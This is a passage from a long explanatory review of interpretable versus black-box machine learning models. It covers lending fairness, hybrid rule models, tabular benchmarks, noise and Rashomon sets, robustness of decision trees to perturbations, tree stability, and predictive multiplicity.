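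At this lender, the simple model was fairer than the complex one only when nobody tried to reduce the disparity. The gain in fairness came from the correction and not necessarily from the complexity, since a lender can also reweigh the data for a logistic regression. Both methods require knowing people's groups during training but not when scoring a new applicant, so they are easier to reconcile with a ban on using race than the reordering in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof.

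One lender provides limited evidence. A broader project on machine learning in credit underwriting, run by the American research organisation FinRegLab, produced results less favourable to simple models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the project, reports that some models did well on many measures at once and beat others on all of them, and that the better models were typically more complex. The paper also found that the choice of measure mattered, and acknowledged limitations in how the team had developed its underwriting models. FinRegLab (2023) names JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth among the project's funders, and large lenders have an interest in being allowed to use complex models.

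A low approval ratio doesn't prove that a lender discriminates. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, distinguishes disparity, a measured difference, from discrimination, which requires a judgement about norms and context. It adds that customer-protection rules in finance often protect people by having lenders refuse them harmful loans, whereas the EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the harm of exclusion. Raising the approval ratio by lending to people who then default would reduce exclusion but wouldn't protect those borrowers from harmful loans.

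### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lawyers call a model a "less discriminatory alternative" if it serves the lender's purpose about as well but leaves a smaller gap between groups. The Rashomon effect suggests such models should often exist, because equally accurate models will probably differ in whom they refuse, and some will refuse fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

A lender can search for a fairer model of similar accuracy without being able to interpret any of the models. Suppose it trains 1,000 versions of a neural network on random resamples of its data, and 300 of them have an AUC within half a point of the best. If their approval ratios run from 0.60 to 0.72, the lender can pick the one at 0.72. It should then check that model on new applicants, because the highest of 300 ratios is partly due to luck. It also has to know or estimate each applicant's group, which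 many lenders don't record.

Interpretable models can make a complete search possible. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues review the methods in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026). For short decision trees, rule lists and rule sets, algorithms can list every model within the chosen margin of error, although this gets slow as the margin or the number of rules grows. For linear and additive models, other methods can work out certain properties of the whole set without listing it. For black boxes, researchers retrain on resampled data and usually find only some of the good models.

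This matters if a regulator asks whether the lender could have used a fairer model that was just as accurate. A lender with a short rule list may be able to prove that no such alternative exists among lists of that kind, while a lender with a neural network can only say that it looked and didn't find one. But there may also be fewer such alternatives among short models, as with the shortest scorecards for the Florida defendants.

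The lender still has to decide how much accuracy an alternative can lose before it stops serving its purpose. Alcarva's reweighing lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Some lenders would consider that equally accurate, while others would object to the extra defaults.

### Readable rules for some applicants only

A hybrid model is meant to avoid the choice between a readable model and a complex one. A short set of rules decides the cases it covers, and a black box decides the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example that predicts whether criminal defendants in Florida will reoffend. The rules predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes, and reoffending for people aged 24–30 with more than five. A random forest makes the prediction for everyone else.

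If a lender did this, some refused applicants would get the actual rule as their reason, while others would get a post-hoc explanation. Suppose the rules decide 80 of 100 applications from group A and 30 of 100 from group D. The lender could truthfully say that 55% of its decisions are readable, but the readable share would be 50 percentage points higher for group A than for group D.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured this gap for four methods of building hybrid models. They used the Florida data and two US census datasets, one on income and one on employment, but no lending data. For each method and dataset, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. They then compared coverage by age, sex and race.

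The gaps were largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people, which is where a hybrid model is most useful. Some gaps were close to 100 percentage points, meaning the rules were used for nearly everyone in one group and the black box for nearly everyone in another. With one method, the rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than others. This is probably because rules like those in the example cover older people with few prior crimes, and African-American defendants in these data were younger and had longer criminal records on average.

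Coverage measures only who gets a decision they can follow, so a gap in coverage is not necessarily a gap in outcomes. A rule that covers mostly applicants from group D could refuse them, and they might prefer the black box.

The problem seems fixable with little loss of accuracy or simplicity. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a coverage gap above five percentage points in the training data. The gap also shrank on new data, while accuracy hardly changed and the rule lists became only slightly longer. The predictions often became more equal as well. On the Florida data, one method's models with the highest coverage identified different shares of reoffenders among men and women. The average difference was about 0.25 when the coverage gap was limited to 25 points, and about 0.18 when it was limited to five.

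The limit did not make coverage less arbitrary for individuals. Among equally accurate hybrid models, the same person often got a readable rule from some and the black box from others, and this happened about as often with the limit as without it.

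## Tabular benchmarks: what interpretability costs in accuracy

The readable models in the FICO competition lost no accuracy, and those for Kentucky defendants lost about a point of AUC. But loan defaults and reconvictions are hard to predict, so these results may not hold for other data. To find out how much accuracy interpretable models usually lose, researchers compare models on dozens or hundreds of tables from many fields.

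### Studies that find little or no cost

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search for good settings for every model. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

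This is a modest claim because it denies only a strict trade-off. A few datasets on which an additive model ties or wins are enough to refute such a trade-off, even if additive models lose by a little on most of the others. Twenty datasets are also too few to measure an average difference of a point or less very precisely.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study, testing 16 interpretable methods on 137 datasets for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for yes-or-no classification. They left out synthetic datasets because many come from exact physics equations, which would favour methods that search for formulas. In regression, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) at the top. The researchers could also predict fairly well from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best. In classification,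 there was no stable order and the same characteristics did not usefully predict the best method, so a developer with a yes-or-no outcome has to try several.

Billa and colleagues also found that methods that explicitly search for a sparse model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Similarly, when researchers looked for the best rule list for Florida defendants, most of the search time went to proving that no better list existed.

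The study doesn't include a black box, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. For the same reason, its tests under distribution shift can rank interpretable models by robustness but can't show whether they are more robust than black boxes.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares XGBoost, a black box, with several additive models on 24 datasets, using default settings. XGBoost was more accurate than a plain sum of curves, with no pair terms, on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but on only five of the ten binary classification datasets.

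### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin attributes results like these to noise, which leaves a complex model little to gain. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she said she had trouble convincing people of this with experiments, so she and her collaborators set out to prove it.

Suppose that a model is wrong on a share E of cases, and that somebody then flips each label at random with probability ρ. A flip makes a right prediction wrong and a wrong prediction right, so the new error is

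E(1 − ρ) + (1 − E)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)E

The noise adds ρ to every model's error and multiplies the differences between models by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a model counts as near-optimal if its error is within two percentage points of the best. Before the noise is added, a simple model with an error of 8% is not near-optimal if a complex model has an error of 5%.

| Share of labels flipped | Complex model | Simple model | Gap |
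|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 1.8 points |
| 40% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 0.6 points |

The simple model is outside the Rashomon set, the collection of near-optimal models, when the labels are clean, but inside it when 20% of the labels are flipped, although neither model has changed. The remaining gap between the two models is also harder to detect. They still disagree on the same cases, but the complex model's average advantage is only 60% as large as with clean labels, so a test needs almost three times as many cases to show it.

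In 2023, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and co-authors extended this account to include how developers respond to noise. When data are noisy, a model's performance on the training data is less predictive of its performance on new cases. A developer who checks models on held-out data will notice that complex ones perform worse than they did in training, and will switch to a simpler family. In a simpler family, a larger share of the models typically performs almost as well as the best one.

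A large Rashomon set doesn't have to contain a readable model, but Semenova and Rudin showed in earlier work with Ronald Parr that it does under two assumptions. Similar models must have similar losses, so that the good models form a region with some width, and simple models must be scattered densely enough that any region of that width includes one. In a scorecard with two inputs, for example, every pair of weights, such as 1.3 and 0.6, is within 0.71 of a pair of whole numbers. If the Rashomon set contains all the weights within 0.71 of some pair, it must contain a scorecard with whole-number weights. With 20 inputs the distance grows to 2.24, so the set must be much wider for the same argument to work.

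This theory explains why simple models often do well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will on any particular dataset. The calculation assumes yes-or-no labels that are all equally likely to be wrong. If the outcome is a number, random noise adds the same amount to every model's mean squared error, so the gap between two models stays the same. Even a small gap can matter to a bank with a million borrowers, which has enough data to detect it and enough loans to profit from it.

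### When the constraint itself improves accuracy

In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy gave a more general account without defining interpretability. They assume that somebody has already decided which models count as interpretable, and that the developer picks the one with the lowest training error. Standard learning theory divides that model's error into the error of the best permitted model and the extra error from choosing a model on limited data, which is mostly overfitting. Allowing only interpretable models can raise the first error but never lower it, and usually lowers the second.

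Suppose the best unconstrained model has an error of 20% and the best readable one 22%. With 500 training cases, overfitting adds eight points to the first and two to the second, so the readable model has the lower error, 24% against 28%. If overfitting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, it will be a quarter as large with 8,000 cases, and the unconstrained model will have the lower error, 22% against 22.5%.

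| Training cases | Unconstrained | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 + 8 = 28% | 22 + 2 = 24% |
| 8,000 | 20 + 2 = 22% | 22 + 0.5 = 22.5% |

The constraint raises accuracy by four points on the small dataset and lowers it by half a point on the large one. If the permitted family included the best model of all, the constraint would not lower accuracy at any dataset size. So even for the same two methods, whether interpretability improves or reduces accuracy can depend on how much data there is.

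### Repairing the data: the New York power grid

Both arguments treat the data as fixed, but Rudin came to favor simple models through a project in which the data were not fixed. She was working with Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, to predict where the power grid would fail. The data included barely intelligible trouble tickets, records of cable installations going back to the 1880s, and many undocumented tables.

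In an interview by Scallan, Rudin says she started with a black box, which was "a disaster" because she was recommending repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, she could show them to the company's engineers, who helped her find problems with both the models and the data. After that, she says, accuracy was much better than the black boxes had ever achieved.

This is good evidence that people can use a readable model to improve their data. It is weaker evidence that readable models are themselves more accurate, because Rudin doesn't describe training a black box on the repaired data. Since the algorithms in that project differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, a black box would probably have gained about as much from the repairs. The readable model's main use might then have been to clean the data, whichever model the company went on to use.

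Benchmarks miss this benefit entirely, since nobody gets to ask an engineer what a column means.

### The gap on TabArena in 2026

*TabArena* (2025) introduces a benchmark that is updated as new models appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, after removing duplicates, tables extracted from images, artificial data and tasks where nobody would need a prediction in practice. For most models, they try the default settings and 200 random alternatives. An entry marked "tuned" uses the best settings, and one marked "tuned and ensembled" averages the predictions from several good settings.

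The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B a rating of R_B, the expected share of datasets on which A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a 91% win rate. Erickson and colleagues set the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

They also report improvability, the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best entry on the same dataset, averaged over all datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the whole leaderboard as of October 2026, when it had 99 entries. The table shows six of them, with EBM, LightGBM and the linear model in their tuned and ensembled versions.

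| Entry | Elo | Average rank | Improvability | Elo, classification | Elo, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 25.4 | 12.5% | 1,571 | 1,688 |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 38.7 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 55.0 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest (default) | 1,000 | 79.2 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear model | 988 | 80.1 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 435 |

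LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables, often synthetic ones. The user gives the network the labelled training cases together with the new case, and it predicts the outcome in one pass, without any fitting to the dataset. The calculation runs through millions of weights and can involve every training case at once, so nobody can follow it.

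The EBM came 58th. The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat it on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. On this evidence, interpretability reduces accuracy very consistently.

### How large the gap is in practice

Elo counts wins but ignores their margins, so a model that beat another by 0.001 of AUC on ten datasets out of eleven would lead by 400 points. Improvability better reflects the size of the difference. For classification, it is 22.1% for the EBM, 19.3% for LightGBM and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular. If all three had exactly these values on a yes-or-no dataset and the EBM's AUC were 0.850, LightGBM's would be 0.855, Kumo-Tabular's 0.876 and the best entry's 0.883.

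Losing half a point of AUC is acceptable in exchange for being able to read the model, and a loss of that size is consistent with the Kentucky results. A loss of two and a half points is more serious.

The results for plain accuracy are similar. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests many methods on four collections of classification datasets, including the 38 from TabArena, with at most 1,600 training cases per dataset. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

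| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM matches boosted trees on two of the collections, and is one point behind on another and two points behind on TALENT. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression does much worse than the EBM on every collection, so replacing straight lines with curves recovers most of the accuracy that a developer loses by choosing a simple formula.

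Tuning also affects how accurate an EBM looks beside other models. With default settings, the EBM's Elo for classification on TabArena is 1,245, higher than XGBoost's 1,225 and LightGBM's 1,185 but lower than CatBoost's 1,377. LightGBM and XGBoost gain much more from tuning and ensembling than the EBM does, though CatBoost gains less. A study that compares an EBM with LightGBM or XGBoost at default settings can therefore find no loss of accuracy where a study that tunes and ensembles the models finds a small one.

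### Regression

Additive models lose more accuracy when they predict a number than when they predict a category. On TabArena's regression datasets, the ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM 89% of the time, compared with 66% for classification. But there are only 13 regression datasets, and the margin of error on the EBM's rating extends 190 points below it.

Eisenberg and colleagues found the same pattern on 119 regression datasets from TALENT. They divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that 1 is roughly the error from always predicting the average. The EBM scored 0.601, CatBoost 0.537 and TabICLv2 0.479. The EBM's error was 12% higher than the boosted trees' and 25% higher than the foundation model's. Billa and colleagues ranked EBMs near the top for regression, but only among interpretable models, whose accuracy gap with other models is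 largest on regression.

### What changed after June 2025

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in June 2025, the top three models were TabM and RealMLP, both neural networks, and LightGBM. Foundation models could handle only some of the datasets, but were already well ahead on small ones. By October 2026 they could handle the rest, and TabM had fallen to 24th place, RealMLP to 21st and LightGBM to 25th.

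So developers now give up more accuracy when they choose an interpretable model, mainly because the best black boxes have improved. A developer who chose an EBM in 2025 gave up the small advantage of boosted trees or a tuned neural network. The alternative is now a foundation model that far outperforms all of these, often without any tuning.

Pretraining on other tables limits overfitting without making the model simpler. This also weakens the argument that readable models have an advantage on small datasets, where a flexible model has too little data to learn from and may overfit.

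### Three limits of the leaderboard

TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense. Hospitals and banks more often train on past cases and predict future ones, or train at one site and use the model at another. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes datasets of these kinds, as well as much larger ones. TabPFN-3.5, another foundation model, has ratings that imply it beats LightGBM on 79% of datasets in BeyondArena and 93% in TabArena. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, acknowledges that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets, though it finds that TabPFN-3.5 does not trail them on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. The BeyondArena leaderboard has no EBM, so the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model under realistic conditions is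 less certain than the TabArena figures suggest.

The second limit is that an EBM on the leaderboard may be an average of several EBMs. TabArena trains eight copies of most models on different parts of the data and averages them, and its ensembled entries also average over several settings. Averaging the scores of additive models, as in regression, gives another additive model, but if their probabilities are averaged instead, the log-odds no longer split into one curve per input. A hospital that wanted a single set of curves might do slightly worse than the leaderboard indicates.

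Erickson and colleagues note that they tested models without any work on the inputs, and that such work could change the ranking. Rudin and the engineers did this kind of work in New York.

### Interactions that curves leave out

Additive models lose accuracy mainly when the effect of one input depends on others. For example, the number of bicycles people rent at 8 a.m. depends on whether it is a working day. A single curve for the hour averages the commuters' two peaks with the midday peak at weekends and fits neither. An EBM can add a pair term for hour and working day, but it has no term for three inputs at once.

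*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* demonstrates this with simulated data in which the effect of one input depended on the signs of two others. A plain additive model explained 48% of the variation in the outcome, an EBM with pair terms explained 71%, and the paper's method, CALM, explained 99%. CALM draws several curves for an input and uses simple conditions to choose among them. For example, the hour of the day can have one curve for working days and another for days off.

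On the 24 real datasets, CALM was never less accurate than the plain additive model, and it typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap between that model and XGBoost. But the EBM with pairs was more accurate than CALM on eight of the 14 regression datasets and three of the ten classification datasets, and CALM was more accurate on only one. CALM's main advantage is that it is easier to read. In a small study, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly from its curves and 34% from the heat maps of a pairwise model. They all used the two models in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

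### Putting a readable last step on a foundation model

Other researchers start from a foundation model and replace only its final calculation. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, do this with TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2. Their method, KernelICL, keeps the part of the network that turns each case into a list of 512 numbers. It then compares the new case's numbers with those of every training case, gives more weight to the closer ones, and predicts the weighted average of their outcomes:

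prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

If four past borrowers have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all but the third defaulted, the predicted risk is 80%. A loan officer can look up the four borrowers and judge whether they resemble the applicant.

On 55 yes-or-no datasets, the best version of KernelICL was right 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.05% for a single copy of TabICL. The claim that KernelICL comes within 0.2 points of its base model is based on this comparison. But TabICL normally averages 32 predictions, which raises its accuracy to 83.33%.

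A larger problem is that each prediction draws on too many past cases. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which equals k when k cases share the weight equally and is about 3.6 for the four borrowers. In the most accurate version, the perplexity averaged 29% of the training cases. For a bank with 5,000 past loans, that is about 1,400 borrowers, too many for a loan officer to look through. A version that uses only the five nearest cases is easy to inspect, but its accuracy drops to 81.28%, which is 1.8 points below the single copy of TabICL and about the same as untuned boosted trees.

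The five nearest cases seem to be meaningful. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL chose neighbours that were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body-mass index, the main known risk factors, than those chosen by an ordinary comparison of the inputs. It classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients correctly, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary method.

Eisenberg and colleagues' method, TICL³, explains each prediction in terms of inputs instead of past cases. It first fits one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find the 400 most similar training cases and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas, and the sum's coefficients show how much each input added to the score.

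This model was more accurate than the EBM on all four collections of classification datasets, by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average. In regression its error was 0.515, compared with 0.601 for the EBM and 0.479 for TabICLv2.

### Whether a readable last step is enough

Both methods have an advantage over a post-hoc explanation, because the weights or coefficients that a person reads are the ones that produced the prediction. But in both, the foundation model determines which past cases are similar, and people can't inspect how. Much of the accuracy depends on this step. On ten datasets, the shared formula in TICL³ was right 76.1% of the time by itself and 89.9% with the correction based on similar cases.

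This limits what a reader can do with the coefficients. Suppose a refused applicant learns that the external risk estimate added 0.10 to their score. On a scorecard, they could work out how a better estimate would change the score. With TICL³, a better estimate might also change which 400 cases count as similar, and so change every coefficient. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that small changes in a case can shift the explanation substantially, and that an input with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the prediction by affecting which cases were chosen.

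Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients identify the right inputs, using four simulated tasks in which they knew which inputs had produced each label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³ averaged 0.54, better than the other readable models. The post-hoc method LIME averaged 0.71 when they applied it to TabICLv2, a black box. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because LIME's scores don't make predictions. Still, in these tests, explaining the black box revealed more about what drives the outcome than using a readable model did.

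People can't follow how either method computes its predictions, so neither is interpretable by design. Both would also fail Merry and colleagues' stricter test, which requires a verified account of every part. The loan scorecard also depends on an external risk estimate, but that estimate is one input with a fixed meaning, and the bank can see how many points it adds for each applicant. A physician who suspected that TICL³ had learned the asthma pattern couldn't remove it by setting a single term to zero, because each patient has a different formula.

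## Forecasts under small perturbations: trees, additive models and time series

Benchmarks average over many cases, so they don't show how easily a single prediction could have been different. A hospital might record a patient's blood pressure slightly wrong, the training data might include a few more or fewer patients, or the developer might choose a different model from several equally good ones. Any of these can change the prediction for the same patient, and a model that is robust to one may be very sensitive to another.

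### Reading sensitivity from a curve

In an additive model without pair terms, changing input j from x to x + d changes the score by

fⱼ(x + d) − fⱼ(x)

whatever the other inputs are. A reader can therefore measure the effect of a wrong entry on the graph. If Lⱼ is the steepest slope of curve j, and each input changes by at most dⱼ, then

change in log-odds ≤ Σ Lⱼdⱼ

change in probability ≤ ¼ Σ Lⱼdⱼ

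The quarter appears because a probability moves fastest at 50%, where it changes by a quarter as much as the log-odds. Suppose the age curve never changes by more than 0.05 per year, and the blood pressure curve never by more than 0.02 per unit. If a clerk gets the age wrong by two years and the pressure by five units, the log-odds change by at most 0.2 and the risk by at most five percentage points. This bound holds for every possible patient, tested or not. With a black box, a developer usually has to search for the most harmful change or accept a much looser bound.

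But a readable curve need not be smooth. The curves of an EBM consist of steps, so no maximum slope limits how much a small change in an input can change the forecast. Suppose the age curve jumps by 0.35 in log-odds at 65, and a patient has a risk of 13.0% on the day before their 65th birthday. The next day their log-odds rise from −1.90 to −1.55 and their risk rises to 17.5%. A hospital that admits patients above 15% would turn this patient away one day and admit them the next. If the same rise were spread evenly over the five years around 65, one day would change the risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

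Here, interpretability lets people see the sensitivity but doesn't reduce it. Someone still has to decide that the jump is wrong and smooth it, as happened with the jump at age 86 in the pneumonia model.

Some evidence suggests that an interpretable design can reduce sensitivity even if nobody edits the model. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compares five models that predict the emotion in pieces of music: two black boxes, two versions of these trained to resist tampering, and one interpretable model. After small changes designed to cause errors, the black boxes lost the most accuracy, and their losses varied most from one training run to the next. The interpretable model lost significantly less accuracy than either black box, and its drop in accuracy was much closer to that of the tamper-resistant versions. This tests the constraint directly, but for only one task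 and one interpretable design.

### Attacks on decision trees

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that decision trees, like neural networks, are easy to fool. The usual attacks on networks follow a gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. A tree has no gradient to follow because its output changes only in jumps. One simple attack on trees instead looks for a nearby leaf with a different prediction and adjusts the inputs to reach it. A slower one uses a solver to find the smallest change that works.

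They scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and measured the size of a change by the largest shift in any single input. For an ordinary tree trained on diabetes data, the smallest change that reversed a correct prediction averaged 0.060, which is 12 units for an input that originally ran from 0 to 200.

Chen and colleagues then altered the way a tree chooses its splits. The standard algorithm tries each input and each threshold, and keeps the pair that best separates the training cases. The robust version assumes that an adversary can move any input by up to ε, so a case within ε of the threshold could land on either side. It gives each split the worst score the adversary could cause, and picks the split whose worst score is highest:

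choose input j and threshold η to maximise the minimum of S(j, η) over all changes of at most ε

They illustrate this with ten points. The standard algorithm picks a split that classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to the line that an adversary could push every one to the wrong side. The robust algorithm picks a split that gets only seven right, but still gets seven right after any permitted change. Finding the exact worst case takes too long on real data, so the robust algorithm approximates it. For boosted trees it checks four possibilities: the points near the threshold stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or swap sides.

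The table shows the results for single trees.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Accuracy, robust tree | Smallest change that fools it, ordinary | Smallest change that fools it, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |

An attacker had to change the inputs roughly three times as much to fool the robust trees. The effect on accuracy is less clear because the test sets had only 70 to 154 cases. On the diabetes data, the drop in accuracy amounts to nine more misclassified patients.

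Larger datasets give a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to boosted trees. On a genetic dataset with 271,617 test cases, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the smallest successful change rose only from 0.034 to 0.054. Few developers would accept that tradeoff unless they expected attacks. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces a later algorithm, GROOT, that lets developers set how often they expect an attack, and so how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

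These experiments also allow a rough comparison between readable single trees and boosted ones. On the diabetes data, the average change needed to fool the model was 0.060 for the single trees and 0.047 for an ordinary boosted model. On the breast cancer data, it was 0.173 and 0.201. The single trees were therefore slightly more robust on the diabetes data and slightly less robust on the breast cancer data. The improvement in robustness came from the training method, which works for both kinds of model.

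Short rules can be very fragile when the inputs are yes-or-no facts. With the rule list for Florida defendants, one wrongly recorded offence can reverse the prediction for a 40-year-old with three prior offences. Hsu, Chen and colleagues prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) that rule lists are generally vulnerable in this way, because so few conditions separate a person from the opposite prediction. They also attacked short, near-optimal trees for three datasets, including the Florida and FICO data, by flipping one input for each person. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

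That figure exaggerates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the attacker picks the most harmful input to flip for each person. Flipping an input can also require a large change. The answer to "more than three prior offences" can go from no to yes because of one extra offence or four. Hsu and colleagues also did not test a black box the same way, so they show that short trees are fragile, but not that these trees are more fragile than the alternatives.

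### Trees that change when the data change

Small changes in the training data affect trees for a different reason. Suppose that the best first split on age classifies 151 of 200 patients correctly and the best one on blood pressure classifies 150. If corrections to two records lower the count for age to 149, the algorithm will split on blood pressure first instead. This divides the patients into different groups, so the later splits are likely to change too. The new tree may have very different splits from the old one but be about as accurate.

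This is awkward for a hospital that retrains its model as new patients arrive, because doctors who have learned one tree may not trust a replacement that uses different splits. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) aimed to measure and reduce this instability.

They treat a tree as a collection of paths, where each path is a range for every input plus a prediction. For numerical inputs, the distance between paths p and q is

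Σ (|uₚ − u_q| + |lₚ − l_q|) / (2 × range of the input) + λ if the predictions differ

where u and l are the upper and lower limits that a path sets on an input. If one path covers ages 0–50 and another covers 0–60, and ages run from 0 to 100, age adds 10/200, or 0.05. To compare two trees, an algorithm pairs up their paths so that the total distance is as small as possible, and adds a penalty for any path left over. Two trees that ask the same questions in a different order have a distance of zero.

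In one example, Bertsimas and Digalakis used data on 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. They trained a tree on half of the training data and then on all of it. The standard method first produced a tree with four levels and five inputs, then one with two levels and two inputs. The distance between the two trees was 11.21% of the largest possible. That is a lot on this scale, where trees whose thresholds shift by half on average are only about 12.5% apart. Their own method produced two trees that differed only in one threshold, which moved by about 7% of its range, so the distance was 0.18%.

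The method trains many trees on random resamples of the early data, and many more on resamples of all the data. For each tree in the second group, it calculates the AUC and the average distance from the trees in the first. It then discards a tree if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Usually about five trees remain, and the developer chooses from these.

Across six medical datasets, the most stable of these trees were on average 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones were, but their AUC was lower (0.763 compared with 0.800). This gap may overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a stable tree, because the researchers seem to have picked the most accurate tree using the same patients on whom they scored it. Compared with a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC on three of the six datasets.

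The stable trees were also easier to read, with 22% fewer nodes, but this doesn't mean that readable models are generally more stable. Random forests reduce instability by averaging many trees, and in the same experiments the inputs they ranked as important varied less across splits of the data than those of either kind of single tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis also cite a proof that in regression, using fewer inputs makes a model less stable. Readable trees, then, have usually been more sensitive to the training data, and the stable-tree method recovers only part of the lost stability. Additive models have an advantage here because they can stay readable after averaging, as the pneumonia model did.

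The list of good models is much more stable than the choice of the best one. If K of the n training cases change, any model's error can rise by at most K/n and the lowest error can fall by at most K/n, so a model that was within ε of the best is still within ε + 2K/n. With 10,000 cases and 100 changes, the margin grows by two percentage points. When Hsu and colleagues changed 6% of the cases in four datasets, more than 80% of the near-optimal trees stayed within the original margin.

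### Equally good models that disagree

Even with perfect records and fixed training data, the developer usually has a choice of models. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, ask how many people's predictions depend on that choice. They start with the most accurate model, h₀, and look at all its rivals within a small margin of error:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival disagrees with h₀.
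- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single rival.

Their example has 100 people and two yes-or-no facts, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome is yes when exactly one of the facts is true. A linear classifier, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, can't represent that pattern. It can classify at most 75 people correctly, and there are four ways to do so.

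| First fact | Second fact | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

All four models are equally accurate and equally easy to read, but each is wrong about a different group of 25 people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The four models give conflicting predictions for every person, so the ambiguity is 100%.

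Marx and colleagues then measured both quantities for linear classifiers on eight recidivism datasets. On training data from 5,380 of the Florida defendants, the best classifier was wrong 32.7% of the time. One rival whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of defendants got a different prediction from at least one such rival. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. When the task was to predict violent crime in Florida, the developer's arbitrary choice of classifier could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-American defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

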